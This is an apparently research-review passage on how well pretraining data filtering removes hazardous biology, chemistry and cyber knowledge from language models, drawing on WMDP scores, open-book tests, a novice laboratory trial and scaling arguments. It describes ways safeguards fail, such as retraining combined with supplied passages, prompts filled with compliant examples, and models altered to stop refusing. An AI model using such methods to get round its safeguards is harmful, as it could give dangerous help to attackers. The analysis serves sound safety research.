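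The filtered models scored close to guessing on the closed-book test but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. Filtering had removed the facts but barely affected the models' ability to read about them. In their summary of the study on EleutherAI's blog, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small gap on the open-book test arises because the best answers combine the passage with what a model already knows.

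The closed-book result also helps explain why the strong-filter model still scored well above guessing on WMDP when it could see the options. The new questions probably offered fewer shortcuts, because the researchers told Claude which letter should be correct and asked it not to make that option the longest. If so, part of the filtered model's remaining WMDP score comes from test-taking skill. But the new questions may also cover narrower facts, and they come from the same collection of papers as the filter, so they don't test it independently.

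The difficulty of the open-book test is less clear. The paper describes the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but Claude was instructed to write PhD-level questions that needed deep understanding and solid background knowledge. If the questions are trivial, the test mainly shows that a filtered model can find a statement in a short text. If Claude followed its instructions, the result is more worrying, because the filtered models must have known enough general biology to understand specialist material. Giving the questions and abstracts to non-experts would show which description is right.

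The conditions were also easy for the model because every passage was relevant and contained the answer, whereas a real search also returns pages that are wrong, irrelevant or in conflict with each other. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is too short for several full papers at once. Many current models can take in far more text. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a filtered model could assemble an answer from many sources, which would be closer to how someone would use one.

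Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, lowered scores even when the answer was in the prompt, because it acts on hazardous text from any source. Filtering affects only what the model learned in pretraining, so the two defences complement each other. However, none of the defences held when the researchers combined retraining with supplied passages.

### Whether a search tool makes the model redundant

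O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to worrying about supplied passages. Anyone who can connect a model to a search tool can also use it directly, so the model probably adds little. The objection is strongest when the model only repeats a page the user already has open. Most of the text their filter removed came from web pages and published papers, so a patient person could presumably find much of it without a model.

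But a user who finds a paper may not understand it. A model can pick the relevant paper out of hundreds, explain its terms, combine it with another and answer follow-up questions. This help requires general scientific knowledge, which filtering is meant to preserve. A filtered model might therefore add a great deal for someone who can't follow the literature, but a user who understands it and only has trouble finding a particular result needs just the search tool.

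The open-book test can't settle this because it compares models with each other, not people who have a model with people who don't. A more direct experiment would give three groups of people the same search tool and the same task in a harmless specialist subject. One group would have no model, one a filtered model and one an unfiltered model. If the group with the filtered model did only as well as the group with no model, O'Brien and colleagues' objection would be right. If it did as well as the group with the unfiltered model, and both beat the group with no model, the filter would offer little protection against anyone with a search tool.

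The answer may change if more capable models can learn a dangerous subject from only a few examples found with a search tool. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject before answering. A monitor that reads this reasoning would have much more evidence than one that reads only the request. This is a good argument for companies that run models on their own servers, but not for developers of open-weight models.

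For closed systems, the open-book result supports O'Brien and colleagues' proposal of a database for trusted users, since a filtered model can evidently use at least short passages on subjects it wasn't trained on. But the company would still have to stop other users from pasting in similar passages. Circuit breaking would interfere with the database's use, because it would stop the model from processing hazardous text for anyone, including vaccine researchers as well as attackers. The company could keep a version without circuit breaking for trusted users, but then it would again be running two models.

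### Inferring what the filter removed

Filters look for text that states or discusses hazardous facts, but other documents may imply those facts. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) studied whether a language model can infer a fact from clues in separate training documents, an ability the paper calls inductive out-of-context reasoning. The reasoning is "out of context" because the clues appear only in the training data, not in the prompt.

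In their best-known experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements about how far and in which direction five unnamed cities lay from known cities. Paris, for example, was called "City 50337". The hidden cities were all well known, and each had about 5,000 training examples. The researchers used known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single distance would reveal the answer, and added small errors to the distances. When asked to name each hidden city, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the city's country and local food, although its fine-tuning data contained no such questions.

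Other experiments gave more mixed results. After training on the inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions, GPT-3.5 could often write down simple functions, such as *x* + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. In another task, it had to work out which two functions had produced its training examples, without any names for them. It beat the baseline but did poorly overall. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers used to compare them, which suggests that the ability may increase with model size. The researchers caution that the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI's service fine-tuned them.

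These experiments are only a loose analogy for a filtered corpus. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to infer that a new label referred to it. A model trained on filtered text would have to infer a fact that was never stated in its training data. Many facts in biology can't be deduced and have to be discovered by experiment. The fine-tuning data also consisted almost entirely of clues, with thousands of short statements about each place, whereas in a pretraining corpus the clues would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues note, though, that the variety of pretraining data might help.

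They concluded in 2024 that current models were unlikely to make such inferences in safety-relevant settings, which would require much more complex reasoning. That was reasonable for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it is weak reassurance about the far more capable models of 2026. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the idea by studying whether models use facts stated in earlier training data to explain examples they see later. It also cites evidence that models can describe behaviour they were trained to show, even though nobody has described it to them.

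None of these experiments used models trained on filtered data, and none of the three main filtering studies was designed to test for inference. The filtered models' ordinary scores still provide some evidence, because a fact a model infers during training becomes part of what it knows. If O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had inferred many of the answers to the WMDP biology questions, they would have scored above chance with the options hidden. They didn't, so they seem to have inferred few of those answers from the remaining text. This is weaker evidence about larger models, or about facts that the benchmark doesn't cover.

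Rathi and Radford tested two kinds of token filtering, loss masking and removal. Only loss masking leaves the medical words in the text as context. Models trained with removal needed more retraining to recover their medical knowledge than those trained with loss masking. The loss-masked models may have inferred some medical knowledge from context, or they may only have become familiar with the words.

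Models can also learn from small amounts of target text that filters would struggle to catch. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a little French. It learned this directly, not by inference, but a developer would find the two hard to tell apart in a filtered model. To separate them, researchers could invent a fact, add training documents that imply it without stating it, and test whether the trained model can answer questions about it.

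The usual scoring method is more likely to miss inference that happens while the model is answering. A tester who only reads the probabilities of the four answer letters doesn't let the model reason in writing. Treutlein and colleagues didn't allow written reasoning either. A model trained to reason step by step might combine several harmless facts it remembers into an answer it never stored, which would make it more capable than its score suggests. Testers could check by scoring the filtered and unfiltered models twice, once with immediate answers and once after written reasoning. If reasoning narrowed the gap between their scores, the filter would protect less than the standard score implied.

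### Filtering facts and filtering behaviour

Developers also filter text to change how a model behaves, not only what it knows. Two studies from 2025 suggest that removing toxic text can leave a model less polite and easier to misuse after safety training or a similar correction than if the text had been kept.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic output. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, by shifting some of their internal signals as they generated text, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text ended up less toxic than the model trained on none.

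The researchers suggest this is because a model must see enough toxic text to represent toxicity distinctly. If it has seen little, its internal signals for toxicity may overlap with those for unrelated subjects, so that suppressing the toxicity signals also disrupts the others. In support, they found that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal signals recognised toxic text slightly better in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without it.

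In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful web text more broadly. They also rewrote much of the harmful material with explanations of why it was harmful, turned some of it into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and marked unsafe passages with a special tag. Against a model with 1.7 billion weights trained this way, 8.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 38.8% before. The improvement came from the whole procedure, so it isn't evidence that removal works by itself. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both this study and the 4chan study found that filtering alone sometimes left safety-trained models less robust to certain attacks.

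O'Brien and colleagues checked this on the same two models they attacked by fine-tuning, both from Maini and colleagues. They filled the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then made a new request. The filtered model was substantially more likely to comply than the unfiltered one.

Their distinction between knowledge and propensities would explain why this attack worked. A readiness to comply is a propensity and doesn't depend on precise information, so a few examples in a prompt may be enough to bring it out.

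The best evidence for this comes from using the same kind of attack on both kinds of filter. O'Brien and colleagues also put 16 worked biology questions into the prompts of their own models. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one on hazardous biology, as expected if examples can show a way of answering but can't supply missing facts. For harmful requests, showing the model a way of answering gave the attacker most of what they needed.

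The explanation is plausible but not well tested. The biology models had 6.9 billion weights and no safety training, while the models filtered for harmful text had 1.7 billion and had been trained to follow instructions. The measures differ too, since one counts correct answers and the other judges how fully a model complies. Size, safety training or the quality of the filters could account for some of the contrast. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train three models of equal size, one on an original corpus, one on a copy without the hazardous facts and one on a copy without the toxic text, then give all three the same safety training and attacks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the evidence on harmful pretraining data as mixed and calls for more work on how such data shapes behaviour.

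Rathi and Radford suggest a related reason why filtering seems to make toxicity harder to control. They think a filtered model recognises medical questions by their unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words, so a model trained without it lacks this signal and has to judge the words in context.

However, they are more optimistic than O'Brien and colleagues about filtering for behaviour. They expect their results to extend to filters meant to better align models with their developers' intentions, such as removing stories about AI systems that turn against people, or text about how researchers test models for deception. Both groups would expect the second filter to help, because it mostly concerns knowledge. The first concerns a propensity, and on O'Brien and colleagues' account, removing the stories might do little or even make the behaviour harder to correct.

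A developer who filters pretraining data to improve a model's behaviour can't judge the result by a hazardous-knowledge score, or by how the model behaves straight after pretraining. In the 4chan experiment, the model that looked best before correction was not the best afterwards. The developer should instead compare filtered and unfiltered models after giving both the intended safety training, and should test them with attacks that fill the prompt with examples of bad behaviour.

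## How far question scores stand for practical capability in biology, chemistry and cyber

Developers filter hazardous text so that models give less help to people who want to cause harm, but WMDP only measures how many questions a model answers correctly. A low score shows that a model can't help an attacker only if three assumptions hold. The questions must cover the knowledge an attacker needs. A model that fails them must lack that knowledge rather than just be bad at the test. And the model must have no other way to help, such as general skill or a search tool. To conclude that the filter prevents harm, a developer must also assume that the attacker would have failed without the model's help.

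Li and colleagues checked only whether scores on the public questions track more sensitive knowledge, and they did so only in biology, using 122 questions they had withheld. Another version of their paper reports that a second, larger model, Yi-34B, also scored similarly on the public and withheld questions. The paper says this demonstrates that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. That claim is too strong, because nobody tested what people could do with the models' help.

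### Biology: facts and laboratory skill

WMDP's biology questions mostly test knowledge of published facts, such as which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Li and colleagues left out some areas of biology because listing them publicly could be dangerous, so a low score is weaker evidence about those areas. They also write that much of the knowledge in their questions about making an agent is easy to find online, even for someone with little skill, so an attacker might not need a model for it.

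Laboratory work also depends on skills that a list of facts doesn't supply, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, working out why, and having the manual skill to carry out the next attempt. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP doesn't directly measure a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and that such help may also require the model to interpret images and use tools.

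Some newer tests are closer to practical work. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes ProtocolQA as 82 multiple-choice questions based on published laboratory protocols in which a step has been changed or omitted. The model has to identify what to correct. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and failed experiments in virology but excludes explicitly hazardous material.

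The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 open-weight models on the text-only part of a 2026 version of VCT and on three related tests. In three of the four tests (VCT, molecular biology and human pathogens), each question has a list of statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten. The fourth test, World-Class Biology, requires written answers, which three of the 13 models grade by majority vote.

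| Test | Text-only questions | Human comparison | Best of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |

The human figures are only rough guides. In the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, for instance, experts answered only questions matched to their fields, while the models answered every question. Even so, all 13 models beat the human figure on the human pathogen test, with the lowest scoring 48.3%. The Beam report cautions that VCT doesn't measure whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory or do better with a model's help.

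None of the three main filtering studies used VCT or a similar test, so nobody has shown how much a biology filter lowers a model's troubleshooting ability. The effect could be large, since the removed papers include descriptions of methods, or small, since much of troubleshooting is general laboratory sense that a model can pick up from harmless biology.

The models from those studies are probably too weak to settle this. The coding model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored 78.1% on WMDP biology but only about as well as human experts on VCT. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8% on WMDP biology, so it would probably get very few VCT questions right, and filtering could hardly lower its score.

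A stronger pair of models could differ in score, but VCT has only 107 questions. If exactly one of the two models were right on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.3 points. The test could detect a ten-point difference but would often miss a five-point one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on whether models help people with practical biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a viral vector used in gene therapy. Making viruses from their sequences is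 also one of the six topics in WMDP biology, so the trial tested practical skill in a topic that the benchmark covers with questions.

The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants received safety training but no protocols and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

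| Result | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The models made no significant difference to completion of the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. This is weak evidence that they didn't help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

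After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Other results lean towards some benefit. People with the models got at least slightly further than people without them at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

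The trial also suggests why high test scores didn't lead to more finished work. The models readily gave participants step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write benchmark questions using the right technical terms. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

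The trial does not show that models are harmless in biology. It used models from mid-2025, and its participants had four hours of training in how to use them. People with more laboratory experience might get much more out of the same models. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

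### What a ten-point fall on WMDP means for a novice

The filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested lowered scores on the harder-to-guess WMDP biology questions by about nine points. The trial can't show how many fewer people would succeed in a laboratory as a result, because it compared leading models with no model at all. To convert points into success rates, researchers would need results for several models with different WMDP scores.

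The trial does suggest a rough ceiling on a filter's effect. Unless a filtered model is worse than no model, a filter can't take away more help than the unfiltered model gave. If models make success 1.42 times as likely, removing them completely would lower the success rate on a typical task by about 30%. At the top of the interval, 2.62, the drop would be about 62%. A filter that leaves a model with its general biology knowledge should have a smaller effect in either case.

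The effect might be much smaller for these participants, because the clearest benefit was in cell culture. Growing cells is an ordinary skill in medical and biological research, and a filter for hazardous biology is supposed to leave that knowledge in place. The models seemed to help less with assembling DNA and producing the virus, where specialised knowledge matters more, so a filter would have less help to remove there.

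This could change as models improve. A model that reliably gave the right DNA sequences would remove an obstacle that stopped many participants, and its specialised knowledge might then matter a great deal. Filtering could also leave gaps in a model's knowledge that lead it to give confident wrong answers, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did about botulism. A novice who trusted those answers might do worse than with a search engine alone.

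Testing this directly would take a large trial. If 10% of novices with an unfiltered model and 7% of those with a filtered one completed the core tasks, researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of cell culture alone could be smaller, since detecting a gap as large as 69% versus 55% takes only about 185 people per group, but a hazard filter is least likely to affect that task. Counting how many intermediate steps people complete, as Hong and colleagues did, seems the best compromise.

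*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for studies of how much models increase an attacker's capabilities and for shared pretraining filters, but lists them as separate priorities. No published study seems to have combined the two by giving people filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

### Chemistry: few questions and no separate results

There is much less evidence on filtering chemistry. WMDP has only 408 chemistry questions, so a single score of about 40% has a standard error of 2.4 points. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 3.4 points. This falls to about 2.2 if researchers compare the models question by question and exactly one model is right on 20% of the questions. A filter would have to lower the score by at least four points, and perhaps seven, before researchers could distinguish the drop from chance.

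Of the three main groups, only Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical weapons. But they filtered it together with biological, radiological and nuclear text. They report one combined WMDP score, which fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and don't say how much of the fall came from chemistry.

The published combined score is consistent with very different effects of the filter on biology and chemistry. Suppose the score covers only the biology and chemistry questions, 24% of which are chemistry, and the unfiltered model scored 33.7% in both subjects. If the filter had no effect on chemistry, the biology score would have fallen by 3.8 points. If the filter reduced the chemistry score to the level of guessing, the biology score would have fallen by only about one point.

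Radiological and nuclear knowledge are two of the filter's four targets, but WMDP has no questions on either. A lower WMDP score therefore can't show whether the filter removed that knowledge.

Li and colleagues considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazard, but they applied their unlearning method only to biology and cybersecurity. They were unsure whether the safety benefit of removing chemistry knowledge would outweigh the loss of general ability. The same doubt applies to filtering, since a chemistry filter may have to remove a good deal of text about industrial chemicals, medicines and pesticides.

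In chemistry, too, an attacker with the necessary knowledge would still face practical obstacles. Li and colleagues expect that an attacker would struggle to buy materials from ordinary suppliers and to do careful work outside a well-equipped laboratory. A model could answer every benchmark question correctly and be little help with either. The questions also don't test troubleshooting, so a model that gets many of them wrong could still help someone find out why a reaction failed.

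Convincing text can fall short of practical help, as one developer's assessment shows. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open-weight models, describes tests on versions altered so that they no longer refused, assuming an attacker working at home. The altered models produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but the developers judged that none contained enough information to use alone or added to what is already on the web. This is the developers' own judgement of medium-sized models on a limited number of cases, so it doesn't rule out help from stronger ones.

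*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) combines automated tests with studies of how much the model helps people, because Amazon's safety threshold depends on whether a non-expert could reliably produce and use a weapon with the model's instruction. One of the automated tests, Chem-Vision, covers 105 chemicals sorted into dangerous, safe and contested, and checks whether the model answers safe questions and refuses dangerous ones. This test is useful before release, but a model could pass it by refusing to share knowledge that a filter had failed to remove.

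### Cyber: knowledge mixed with programming skill

In cybersecurity, a low question score is weaker evidence that a model can't help an attacker than it is in biology or chemistry. A model that has never read about a particular attack may still understand code well enough to find a flaw in a program. It learns to understand code from ordinary software, most of which would stay in the corpus after text about security was filtered out.

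In WMDP's cyber questions, Li and colleagues emphasize finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, since that stage often demands the most skill. Some of the questions test whether a model can read source code or interpret data such as network packets, which programmers and network engineers also do. Others ask about the uses of particular security tools. A filter should lower scores on the tool questions far more than on the code-reading questions, so a single cyber score would combine two quite different effects.

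A developer could lower the scores on both kinds of question by removing much more text, but that would also make the model worse at programming, one of the main uses of current models. Security knowledge also has more legitimate users than most other hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that removing it may harm defenders as much as attackers, since both often need to understand the same weaknesses.

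As of October 2026, there seems to be no published open experiment comparing a model trained without cybersecurity text with one trained on unfiltered data. The claim that cyber filtering would have greater drawbacks and achieve less is therefore a reasonable prediction rather than a finding.

Finding the cybersecurity text to remove doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. *RedSage* (2026) trained a small classifier to pick cybersecurity pages out of FineWeb, a cleaned web collection of about 15 trillion tokens, then trained a model on those pages to improve its knowledge of security. Others could use such a classifier to remove the pages and train a model on the rest. They would need to report scores for questions about tools and questions about code separately, along with scores on ordinary programming.

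The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and that researchers don't fully understand how training data give rise to particular capabilities. Cyber skill doesn't fit neatly into either group. A filter might remove knowledge of what a tool does, but trying one approach after another is a general problem-solving habit that a model can learn from almost any technical work.

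Tests in which a model has to act measure practical capability better than questions do. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 network tests, for example, require a series of linked steps, so a model has to plan, use tools, read the results and recover from mistakes, none of which four-option questions test.

A small loss of skill at each step also has a larger effect on longer tasks. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a model completes each one 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and it can't retry, it finishes the attack 36% of the time. If filtering lowers its success rate at each step to 90%, it finishes 12% of the time, a drop of two-thirds.

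But that calculation overstates the filter's effect. Models can usually retry a failed step, and a model with web access can look up a tool it doesn't know, much as the filtered biology models could answer questions from a supplied passage. With retries and web access, the loss might almost disappear. Developers can't tell from a WMDP cyber score whether it would, so to evaluate a cyber filter they would need to test the filtered and unfiltered models on the same multi-step tasks with the same tools.

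### Languages, images and much larger models

Even in biology, the published tests cover only a narrow range of what models do. O'Brien and colleagues trained text-only models that hadn't been taught to follow instructions, and tested them in English. They mention that one difficulty of filtering is that web text is in many languages. Their classifier learned only from English documents, so it might miss a hazardous paper in Spanish.

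The English questions might reveal such a miss if the model could use in English a fact it had learned in Spanish. Otherwise, the English score would stay low and give false reassurance. Translating the WMDP questions and retesting both models would be an easy way to check.

Language also affects the safeguards that filtering is meant to support. In the tests for *Apertus 1.5*, responses varied between languages, and the model refused less often in the one language tested that has little training text. Filtering could be particularly valuable in that language, because a model can't reveal knowledge it lacks, even when it fails to refuse. But the filter would have to work in that language too, and classifiers tend to have less training data when text is scarce.

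The text-only scores also don't measure how well a model interprets images. In the 2026 version of VCT, 172 of the 279 questions need an image, so these scores leave out more than 60% of the test. In the laboratory trial, 60% of the participants with language models uploaded images for the models to interpret. A model that can judge from a photograph whether cells are healthy offers practical help that WMDP doesn't measure. Filtering such a model's training data would also be harder, because a blocklist can't find terms in a scanned page or a diagram unless software first turns them into text.

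The difference in scale is even larger. Beam took nearly 150 times as much training compute as each of O'Brien and colleagues' models, by a rough measure that multiplies the weights used for each token by the number of training tokens. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token, and its developers pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

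Beam's corpus is also about 43 times as large as the one in the filtering study. If a filter let through the same share of hazardous documents in both, the larger model would be trained on about 43 times as many of them. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but their models were much smaller, and no published experiment seems to show whether that trend would outweigh the greater exposure to hazardous documents.

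Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model with a high score might still be safe because it couldn't combine what it knew into a working plan. That argument weakens as models get better at planning. A strong model may also be able to make up for facts filtered out of its training data by searching, calculating and testing ideas, which a 7-billion-weight model can do only poorly. If so, a low WMDP score is weaker evidence of safety for the stronger model.
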